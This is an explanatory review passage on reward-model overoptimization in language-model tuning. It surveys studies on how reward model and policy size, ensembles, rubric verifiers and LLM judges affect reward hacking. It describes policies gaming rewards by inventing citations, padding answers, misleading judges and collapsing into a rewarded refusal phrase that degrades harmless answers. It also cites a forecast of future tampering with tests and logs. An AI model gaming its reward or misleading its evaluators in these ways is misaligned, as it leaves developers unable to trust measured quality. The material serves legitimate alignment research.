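They also tested whether the threshold came from too little data or too little training. A reward model that always guesses 50% has a validation loss (its average error on held-out comparisons) of 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss was 0.686, and after four passes through the same 2,000, it was 0.684. After one pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, it was 0.655. The reward models needed new comparisons, since repeating the old ones barely lowered the loss.

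Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They compared reward models at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that the validation loss of one type of reward model falls as a power law in its number of parameters, with a fit that explains 98.9% of the variance. If reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust to overoptimization, a developer could use a law like this before building a larger reward model to predict how far the peak in true quality would move. This would be useful because validation loss is much easier to measure than an overoptimization curve.

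Later evidence counts against the idea that a reward model with lower validation loss delays overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so a large improvement might still help, but loss can't be used to choose between similar reward models. Raychev and colleagues likewise found that a 4B judge taken partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, tuned a policy better than the same judge did later, at 82.3%.

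Wang and colleagues found that more data can't always make up for a smaller model. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as coding and science questions, the 1.5B model failed to generalize from the forum votes however much data it was trained on. The 7B model improved slightly on two of the six tests, but its loss rose on some of the harder ones as the training data increased. Only the 72B model improved steadily on all six. Forum votes probably contain information about correctness that a small model can't learn, because it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor the step from 7B to 72B lowered the loss, although the 72B model did perform better on most of them once the researchers corrected for style.

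### How much tuning can a dataset support?

The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved also implies that developers should increase the KL budget in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one brings no gain and risks overoptimization.

More data raises this ceiling slowly. If 1% of all answers are relevant to any given prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 17%, from about 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations of answer quality. The policy's useful KL divergence from its starting point rises from about 6.4 to 8.7 nats.

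Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer with large budgets can reach at least about 71% of the ceiling, even if the labels are noisy. Their method spends the whole labeling budget on a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair in a small set of answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the tournament has 774 answers. The policy then takes the highest-ranked answer relevant to the prompt or, if the KL budget is tight, the highest-ranked of a random handful of relevant answers.

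The researchers tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4B policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each reward model to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any tuning strength.

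Under best-of-n with consistent labels, a fit using the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained at least 97% of the variance in these peaks at all three sizes. A straight line in the number of comparisons explained 57% at the smallest size. The first fit also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates penalized reinforcement learning. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% of the variance at 0.6B and 96% at 1.7B.

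So returns to data diminish in the same way for small and large reward models, at least between 0.6B and 4B. We can infer little from this about how much a larger reward model helps, because the law doesn't include model size. The closest term is the fraction of answers relevant to a prompt, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. If larger reward models generalize better, enlarging one might act like raising this fraction, though Aouad and colleagues don't test this. Doubling the fraction would have the same effect on the ceiling as doubling the number of comparisons, because the ceiling depends on their product.

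In the theory, comparisons are informative only about the answers that appear in them, but the reward models in the experiment judged new answers to new prompts. Everything they gained therefore came from generalization, which the theory mostly leaves out, so the good fit supports the predicted growth pattern more than the explanation for it. The experiment also added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so part of the benefit of more data may come from a greater variety of prompts.

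Whether quality falls or levels off past the budget depends on the reward model. In the proofs, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of an answer's quality given the comparisons. It can be wrong about individual answers, but it is right on average even for the answers that optimization selects. Further optimization therefore can't make the policy worse, and quality rises to the ceiling and stays there. Real reward models are imperfect estimators, which could explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured and why it shrinks as reward models get larger.

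The experiments can't confirm the flat part because the fits cover only peak gains and best-of-8,192 reaches only 8 nats. Gao and colleagues tested their formula at 10 nats.

### Several reward models instead of a larger one

Coste and colleagues describe overoptimization as a problem at every reward model size that Gao and colleagues tried. They looked for a remedy that takes less compute than enlarging the reward model, which requires pretraining a larger language model. They built an ensemble by fine-tuning five copies of the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined the five scores.

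How the reward models' scores are combined affects whether the policy can exploit one model's error. Suppose four of the five reward models give answer A a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 4, while all five give answer B a score of 1.5. A has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.5, so the policy can still exploit the faulty model. Using the lowest score instead favors B, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average also favors B.

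Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of 44M reward models with a quarter of the labels flipped. Under best-of-n, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement showed no overoptimization up to 8.4 nats, the furthest they could test. All three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

Under PPO, the conservative methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to prevent a decline, which made the policy noticeably worse. Disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the ensemble's average score, but only about 20% when the combined score penalized disagreement. This is direct evidence that the policy was finding answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

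Ensembles did not become less useful as the reward models grew. The table gives the share of prompts on which an ensemble's final policy beat that of a single reward model of the same size, with a quarter of the labels flipped and the gold model as judge:

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, average score | Best-of-n, lowest score | PPO, average score | PPO, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
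| 7M | 58% | 59% | 51% | 58% |
| 44M | 58% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| 1.3B | 72% | 71% | 56% | 63% |

Some settings differed between rows (the 1.3B policies, for instance, had twice as many PPO steps), so small differences between sizes mean little. But an ensemble of five reward models did better than a single one even when each was about as large as the policy. Four members did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse. Coste and colleagues conclude that a developer can combine an ensemble with a larger reward model and benefit from both.

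An ensemble only helps if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Under RLHF, separate pretraining gave a better trade-off between reward and KL, but the overall result, in the words of the subtitle, was that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. If every member has learned that longer answers are better, they will all give a bloated answer a high score, and neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement will catch it. Separate pretraining also gives up most of the savings that made ensembles attractive.

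### Errors that the gold model shares

The same problem affects the gold model. It is also a language model, and if it makes the same mistake as the proxy, a policy can exploit that mistake and raise both scores. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle about something full of holes, the 12M proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest. The gold model gave that sentence 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

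Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real human preferences because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Errors shared by the proxy and gold models would make the decline in true quality look smaller and later than it is, and could also exaggerate the benefit of a larger reward model. A 3B reward model, built on the same architecture as the 6B gold model and trained on its labels, may resemble the gold model more closely than a 3M model does, including in its mistakes. Some of the delay could then come from this resemblance rather than from scoring answers more accurately.

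Using a gold model from a different family than the proxies reduces the risk that they share errors. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model with Qwen3-based proxies and still found that the peaks grew smoothly with more data. They did not measure how the decline changes with reward model size, where shared errors would matter most.

Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for everything, including the model they checked their gold judge against. The gold judge had rated stories from one group of policies clearly above stories from another. A much larger Qwen3 model judged 80 pairs of these stories and agreed with the gold judge on 42, about what would be expected by chance.

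## Does a larger policy exploit the same reward model sooner?

Experiments so far give little evidence that true quality peaks earlier when a larger policy is tuned against the same reward model. In the cleanest comparison, quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two policies, one five times the size of the other. In later studies with policies of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger policies usually gave better answers after tuning, though some of their reward still did not reflect answer quality. None of these comparisons spans more than a 16-fold range of policy sizes, whereas researchers have tested reward models over a thousandfold range.

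### Why a larger policy might find more flaws

Every reward model overrates some answers, and tuning is a search for high-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model favors medical advice that cites studies but can't check that the studies exist. A policy too small to write a believable citation can't exploit this flaw, but a larger one can raise its score by inventing a journal, a year and a sample size.

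Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A reward model compresses many human values into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Tuning then pushes the policy toward whichever is easier to produce. They expect exploits to become more serious as policies become more capable, progressing from padding answers to tampering with the tests and logs that developers rely on.

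In experiments published in early 2022 with agents that were not language models, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. The experiments varied capability in several ways, including model size, training time and how finely the agents could control their actions. In some cases, past a certain level of capability, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively and its true reward dropped sharply. Gao and colleagues, who cite this work, note that these abrupt changes appeared only in some of the environments.

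Gao and colleagues also had their own reason to think that a larger policy's gold score might peak at a substantially lower KL. Making the policy larger while the reward model stays the same makes the reward model relatively smaller, and the gold score peaks earlier when a policy is tuned against a smaller reward model, as the previous section described.

A larger policy might instead exploit the reward model later. It starts with better answers, so more of the answers that score well really are good. For example, it can more often cite a real study instead of inventing one.

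### A 1.2B policy and a 6B policy

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2B policy and a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with a 3B reward model and saw similar results.

The 6B policy gained less gold score from start to peak than the smaller policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score, which Gao and colleagues treat as a measure of how far the policy has exploited the reward model, was also almost the same for both. The 6B policy moved less per training step, so if anything it needed more steps to reach its peak.

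In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, shrinking a and b by the same factor lowers the gain but leaves the peak at the same KL divergence. The earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5 gained 1.36 and peaked at 7.4 nats. A larger policy with a = 0.7 and b = 0.35 would gain 0.7 times as much at every KL divergence, so it would also peak at 7.4 nats but gain only 0.95 there.

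Two policies with the same gap can have gains that aren't equally trustworthy. Suppose the gap starts near zero and is 0.6 at the peak for both policies. The small policy's proxy score has risen by 1.96, and 31% of that rise is illusory. The large policy's proxy score has risen by 1.55, and 39% of that rise is illusory. The two policies exploit the reward model equally by the absolute measure, but the larger one exploits it more by the relative measure because it had less real improvement to make. Later studies use both kinds of measure, and they don't always agree.

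Gao and colleagues conclude that larger policies don't apply more optimization to the reward model. One possible explanation they suggest builds on other researchers' observation that penalized tuning is a form of Bayesian inference, which multiplies prior beliefs by the strength of the evidence. Similarly, the closed-form solution behind DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so the starting policy acts as the prior and the reward model supplies the evidence. A larger policy is a better prior because it imitates human demonstrations more accurately, but the evidence stays the same.

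Strictly, the analogy applies only to tuning with a KL penalty, which these runs didn't use. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes no difference in their setting, because they found that adding a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. But they didn't test the explanation. It also describes the ideal policy, whereas a real tuning run has to find high-scoring answers by trying them, and a larger policy might be better at that.

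Their main caveat is that two policy sizes may be too few to show a trend. A small shift in the peak would also be hard to see. In the invented example from the previous section, a fivefold increase in reward model size moves the peak only from about 7 nats to about 10, and the curves are so flat near the top that a noisy experiment could easily miss the difference. If policy size had an equally large effect in the opposite direction, comparing policies that differ only fivefold might not reveal it.

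Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran a related test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, tuned a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. If the policy is exploiting quirks of the first reward model, its score there will rise faster than its score on the second. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. The team saw similar results when they kept both reward models at 52B parameters and varied the size of the policy.

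This test can't detect exploitation of a bias that both reward models share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same pool of annotators.

None of this rules out an abrupt change in a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues say their policies weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They think later systems could be able to, and that their scaling laws might then break down, so they advise caution about extrapolating those laws.

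### When the policy is also the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a strong effect of size, but their smallest policy overoptimized the most, the opposite of what the survey predicts. They tuned Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three methods and seven values of β, the strength of the KL penalty.

All three methods start from the same quantity, x, which is how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. More exactly, it is the difference between the two answers' scaled log ratios. The methods differ in the loss that they apply to x:

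| Method | Loss | Loss at x = 1 | Loss at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + exp(−x)) | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | 1 − x, or 0 if x is above 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO always rewards the policy for widening the margin between the two answers, though by less and less. SLiC stops rewarding this once the margin reaches 1. IPO penalizes the policy for overshooting a target margin, which may explain why KL stayed lower with IPO than with the other two.

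The 1B policy moved furthest in KL, and it began to lose quality almost immediately with all three methods. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies did much better. The 6.9B policy was less prone to overoptimization, but many of its runs still reached their best win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

Small policies also relied more on answer length. Rafailov and colleagues had each tuned policy answer new prompts and measured how much tuning had changed the probability of each answer. Answer length alone predicted much more of the variation in these changes for the 1B policy than for the two larger ones.

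Length also predicted more of the change in policies that had moved less from their starting points, whatever their size. The measure shows how much of a policy's change, large or small, consisted of favoring answers of a certain length, not how much longer the answers became, so it need not rise as tuning continues. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move, learns the simplest features of the preference data first. This matches the previous section's finding that small reward models rely more on length.

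Length can't fully explain the decline. With a correction for length in its training objective, the 2.8B policy still overoptimized, possibly more than without it.

These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that enlarging the policy alone barely moved the peak, while enlarging the reward model alone delayed it. In DPO, a larger policy also brings a larger implicit reward model, so the peak should come later, which is roughly what Rafailov and colleagues saw.

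The idea that a capable policy will find more flaws also applies less well to DPO. In ordinary DPO, the policy learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and no reward model scores its own answers, so training doesn't search for answers that a reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking isn't well defined for methods like DPO, and they measure a decline in quality instead.

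Rafailov and colleagues checked how often each policy's implicit reward scores ranked the preferred answer first, and compared this accuracy with the quality of the policy's summaries. With DPO and SLiC, the two had little or no relationship. With IPO they were weakly related, but only because larger models were better at both tasks, and among policies of the same size accuracy did not predict quality. This comparison therefore doesn't separate the policy's two roles. Larger policies may resist overoptimization because they are better reward models, but their accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show it.

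### Rubrics and policies of up to 32B

Two studies from 2026 compare more policy sizes under a fixed reward, but neither uses an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. Developers now often tune policies with language models that grade answers or with simple automatic rules, and both can be exploited in similar ways.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies policies trained with rubrics. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model called the verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges met. To check the verifier, the team used a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies. The reference reward is the reward based on the panel's decisions.

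For example, a criterion might require an answer to warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and to suggest asking a pharmacist. A verifier may wrongly give credit for the warning alone. This kind of mistake was the most common in the team's four main runs, all with a 7B policy, and accounted for about a third of the wrongly credited criteria.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Every 25 training iterations, they calculate it over the criteria for which the policy has gained credit since the last check. If a policy earns new credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. The team treats the measured rate as a lower bound because the panel has to be unanimous.

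In one experiment, Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B were tuned on medical questions with the same prompts, training settings and verifier (GPT-4o-mini). All three ended with similar rewards from the verifier, and the larger policies earned higher reference rewards. But the exploitation rate was much the same at every size, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points during training.

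At first this looks inconsistent. If the larger policies are rejected just as often, how can their reference rewards be higher? The exploitation rate covers only new credit, while the reference reward covers everything the policy does. An invented example with 100 equally weighted criteria shows how the two can differ, supposing that half of all new credit is wrong at both sizes and that neither policy loses any credit:

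| Criteria | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Credited before tuning | 40 | 50 |
| Actually met before tuning | 30 | 40 |
| Newly credited during tuning | 40 | 30 |
| Actually met among the new ones | 20 | 15 |
| Credited after tuning | 80 | 80 |
| Actually met after tuning | 50 | 55 |

Both policies get a verifier score of 80, but the larger one meets more of the criteria because it met more of them before tuning. During tuning, it made fewer real improvements than the smaller policy did.

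The timing of the peak has no clear trend with size either. The reference reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. The 32B run ended at step 400, so its reward might have kept rising with more training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and don't compare the three policies at equal KL, so we can't tell whether the 14B policy began exploiting the verifier's weaknesses sooner or simply changed faster.

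The verifier mattered far more than the size of the policy. When the 7B policy was tuned on the same medical questions with a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, its exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise during training.

### A reward that favors refusal

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that should answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used three automatic rewards and Qwen3-VL policies of 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B, the widest size range in any of these studies.

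The outcome-only reward is based on the structure of the answer and strongly favors refusals. The answer-aware reward also gives credit for keywords from a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward adds points for keywords that refer to things in the image and subtracts points for apparent hallucinations.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the judge of true quality. The hacking rate is the share of the tuned policy's answers that it classified as exploiting the reward. The judge also scored each answer from 0 to 10 alongside the same policy's answer from before reinforcement learning. The average difference between the two scores shows whether tuning helped or hurt.

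| Policy | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, evidence-aware | Average score change, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 |

Under every reward, the hacking rate fell as policy size increased, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger policies were better at finding flaws. The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware one at all four policy sizes, because a policy could earn the extra points by naming objects without using them in its reasoning.

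A larger policy still got worse when tuned on a bad reward. Under the outcome-only reward, tuning lowered the average score by 0.98 at 2B and by 0.64 at 32B. The 32B policy gave a worse answer than before on 54.9% of the questions. Its hacking rate was less than half that of the 2B policy, but its drop in score was only about a third smaller. One possible reason is that each policy is compared with itself before tuning, so a policy that used to answer harmless questions well loses more when it starts refusing them.

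The hacking rate is also an imperfect measure of tuning's effect, because the policy might have given some of the bad answers before tuning. Yao and colleagues therefore recalculated it for only the questions where tuning had raised the training reward. At both 2B and 32B, under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware rewards, the hacking rate was higher among these answers than among all answers. So even in the largest policy, the gains in reward were concentrated on answers that the judge rejected.

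The effect of size depended on the tuning algorithm. To compare algorithms, the team used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. They tested three versions of reinforcement learning on policies of 2B, 4B and 8B:

- With GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%.
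- With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, the rate was 67% to 68% at every size, but the average damage to quality grew with size. The share of harmless questions that the policy answered worse than before rose from 79.5% at 2B to 86.1% at 8B.
- With DAPO, which changes how updates are limited, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

Of the results in these studies, the RLOO result comes closest to showing that the same reward harms a larger policy more. Yao and colleagues think that RLOO passes an extreme reward on to the policy very efficiently, so the policy quickly collapses into the rewarded phrase. They suggest that results improve with size under DAPO because larger models can keep their answers varied even when the algorithm limits each update. If results worsen with size under one algorithm and improve under another, a trend measured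 with only one of them may not hold in general.

These results all describe policies at the end of training and don't include KL measurements, so they show how much a policy of each size exploited the reward, but not how soon. The larger policies may have been further from their peaks when training stopped. Every policy came from the same model family, and the judge was a model from that family.

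### Skills that tuning does not target

Preference tuning can also damage skills it was not meant to change, and policy size seems to affect whether those skills get worse or improve. Bai and colleagues compared models before and after preference tuning on seven standard tests, including general knowledge, science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, their small models lost accuracy after tuning, in some cases severely, while their 13B and 52B models gained accuracy. With worked examples in the prompt, the two large models did about as well as they had before tuning.

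Tuning may have helped the large models understand what a question was asking for, without teaching them any new facts. Worked examples also make the task clear, which would explain why the gain disappeared when the prompt included them. The large models did not improve on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

Bai and colleagues warn that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. Testing only the small models would have led them to conclude that preference tuning makes a model lose some of its abilities. They suspect larger models do better partly because they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model learned earlier.

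A larger model may not be enough on its own to keep benchmark performance from falling. Bai and colleagues describe the models in OpenAI's InstructGPT project as somewhat larger than their own 52B model, but that project still mixed ordinary pretraining into its reinforcement learning to prevent such a drop.

One reason to be careful about calling this a change in the shape of the curve is that Bai and colleagues increased the size of the policy and the reward model together, as Gao and colleagues note. The small policies were therefore probably tuned against small reward models, and those reward models may have caused some of their losses.

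The comparison also uses only the models before and after tuning. The small models might have passed a peak in accuracy that the large ones hadn't yet reached. To show that the effect reverses sign with model size, researchers would have to measure accuracy throughout tuning and find that it falls from the start in small models and rises from the start in large ones.

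## Does it matter which of the two models is larger?

A developer with limited computing power must decide how to divide it between the policy and the reward model. Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test of this choice, because they varied both sizes in one set of creative-writing experiments. Enlarging either model usually raised their gold judge's ratings of the stories. When they compared an 8B policy tuned by a 4B reward model with a 4B policy tuned by an 8B reward model, the better pairing depended on how they had trained the reward model.

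### Reward models that write their verdicts

Most of the reward models described so far output a number. A generative reward model, often called a judge, is a language model that reads the prompt and the answers and writes its verdict as text. It keeps the writing ability it learned in pretraining, so it can also work through its reasons before deciding. *Think-RM* (2025) describes such models as more robust than ordinary reward models when preference data are scarce or the answers differ from the training examples.

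The judges in the creative-writing experiments read two stories for the same prompt and write "A" or "B". An Answer-Only judge writes only that letter. The team trained these judges by supervised fine-tuning, which makes the correct letter more likely for each pair of stories in the training data.

A Thinking judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, but its training includes no examples of good reasoning. The judge makes eight attempts at each comparison, and GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method from the previous section, reinforces the ones that end in the correct letter. If six of the eight are correct, training makes those six somewhat more likely and the other two much less likely. A correct attempt with bad reasoning gets the same reinforcement as a correct attempt with good reasoning.

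On pairs of human-written stories, the Thinking judges matched the gold judge's choices more often than the Answer-Only judges did at every size. But in tuning policies, the Answer-Only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight pairings of sizes. This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods.

### Sixteen tuning runs

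The team first trained the gold judge, a 32B model, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs, and the team used those labels to train judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. The policies had 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B or 8B parameters.

The team tuned the policy with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the team discarded the pair. Runs lasted about 460 steps, and the team saved sample stories every 10 steps.

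The gold judge compared the saved stories, and the team turned the judge's choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%.

The researchers tried every policy size with a 4B judge and every judge size with a 4B policy, but did not try other combinations. That gives eight pairings, or sixteen runs with both kinds of judge. The table shows the average of the five highest ratings from each of eight runs:

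| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With Answer-Only judges, the 8B policy paired with the 4B judge beat the reverse pairing by 132 points, winning about 68% of comparisons. With Thinking judges, the 4B policy paired with the 8B judge did better by 86 points.

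Quality kept rising as Answer-Only judges grew to 14B, 3.5 times the size of the policy. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove judging stories is harder than writing them. The 8B Thinking judge slightly beat the 14B one, but the researchers ran each pairing only once, so the 51-point difference may be due to chance.

In a linear fit of the ratings against the logarithm of each model's size, doubling the policy added 176 points and doubling the judge added 136 with Answer-Only judges. With Thinking judges, the gains were 119 and 116. A 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons.

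The fit explains 95% of the variance, but it uses six coefficients to describe sixteen runs. It also assumes that doubling the judge's size helps a small policy as much as a large one. The experiments couldn't test this, because at least one of the two models always had 4B parameters. For the swap between 4B and 8B, the fit implies that the larger policy wins by 40 points with Answer-Only judges and by 3 with Thinking judges. In the actual runs, it won by 132 and lost by 86, respectively. So the fit describes how ratings rise with size but doesn't help much in deciding which model to enlarge.

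### An earlier peak or a different curve?

The choice of judge mattered more as the policy grew. This table covers the four policies tuned by 4B judges. The last column shows how far the best ratings under the Answer-Only judge exceeded those under the Thinking judge:

| Policy | Peak under the Thinking judge | Lead of the Answer-Only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end of the run | −19 |
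| 1.7B | near the end of the run | +94 |
| 4B | around step 320 | +141 |
| 8B | around step 130 | +243 |

Under the Thinking judge, the 8B policy still reached the highest peak rating of the four, but its rating then fell. Under the Answer-Only judge, it kept improving until step 450.

The 4B policy's decline under the Thinking judge was ordinary overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the Thinking judge rose from 1808 to 1971, while its gold rating in the same comparison fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge would have preferred the step-460 stories to the step-320 stories only about 15% of the time.

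Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they say their results don't establish this. Such a difference would contrast with Gao and colleagues' finding that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But Raychev and colleagues measured their peaks in training steps, and without reliable KL records they couldn't rule out that a larger policy changes more with each step.

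If that is the whole explanation, the 8B run would look like the 4B run played about 2.5 times as fast. The 4B policy's last step, 460, would match the 8B policy's step 187, and the 8B policy's remaining 270 or so steps would have no counterpart in the 4B run. The two smallest policies barely got past their peaks, so they have no decline to compare. Testing whether the curves have the same shape would take runs of the smaller policies that last several times longer.

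The results under the Answer-Only judge may not count against the speed explanation, because both policies may still have been improving when training ended. The 8B policy peaked at step 450 and the 4B policy at step 420, whereas the speed explanation predicts an earlier peak for the larger policy. But if the 8B policy moves 2.5 times as fast, the 4B policy would need about 1,100 steps to get as far as the 8B policy did in 450.

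Another experiment suggests that the policies under Answer-Only judges had not yet been tuned so much that their quality fell. When the researchers lowered β, the strength of the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. A policy already harmed by too much tuning should get worse when a weaker penalty lets it move further. The gains from larger Answer-Only judges therefore probably show how fast quality rises early in tuning, and are only weak evidence of when it starts to fall.

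Counting steps also makes judges harder to compare. If a judge often changes its preference when the two stories swap places, more pairs are discarded, and the policy gets less training from the same number of steps.

Even the peak steps are approximate. In one run with an untrained judge, the gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460, and jumps of this size could easily shift a peak by tens of steps. Chance is less likely to explain the order of the peaks across all four policy sizes, but the team would have to repeat the runs to rule it out.

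### What the gold ratings leave out

In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line at the point where the gold rating was highest. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of others open identically. This repetition is a clear side effect of tuning, but the researchers didn't measure how it changes with the size of either model.

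The earlier check with a second, much larger Qwen3 judge compared the two recipes. Each of its 80 pairs contained one story from a policy tuned with an Answer-Only judge and one from a policy tuned with a Thinking judge. The policies had 4B parameters, their judges had 4B or 14B, and the stories came from each run's highest-rated point. The second judge agreed with the gold judge on only 42 pairs, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

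The gold ratings would have predicted a much larger margin:

| Judge that tuned the policy | Answer-Only wins implied by gold ratings | Wins according to the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | about 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 14B | about 33 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

Some of this shortfall was expected, because the gold judge selected the stories being compared, which favors runs it happened to overrate, and the second judge had different instructions. Still, 42 wins instead of the expected 60 suggests that much of the Answer-Only advantage depends on the judge. The second judge never compared stories from larger and smaller models, so the estimated gains per doubling depend entirely on the gold judge.

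Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges might revert to their original models' preferences when they evaluate stories unlike their training data. Because the gold judge is also an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, it might then agree with the other Answer-Only judges for reasons unrelated to quality.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking of the two kinds of judge. They tuned an 8B Meta Llama policy and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. A 4B judge that reasons before answering produced a much better policy than a 14B judge that doesn't. With the 14B judge, the training reward rose while the gold score fell.

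The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and found this essential, whereas the gold judge in the creative-writing study wrote no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues' ranking shows that a policy can earn a higher gold score when trained with a judge half its size than with one almost twice its size. It doesn't establish that reasoning judges produce better answers, because the highest-scoring policies had partly learned to write answers that mislead judges, including the gold judge.

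### The size gap or the judge itself?

How quickly a policy exploits its judge might depend on the gap in ability between them, so that any judge becomes unreliable when the policy gets far enough ahead. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models the success of oversight this way, with success rates falling as the supervised system gets stronger. Alternatively, the speed might depend only on how accurate the judge is, whatever policy it is judging.

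Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a single-author preprint. He discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. He tuned 0.5B and 1.5B policies to solve school math problems, using judges of 0.6B to 8B in 12 policy-judge pairings. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the solution was right.

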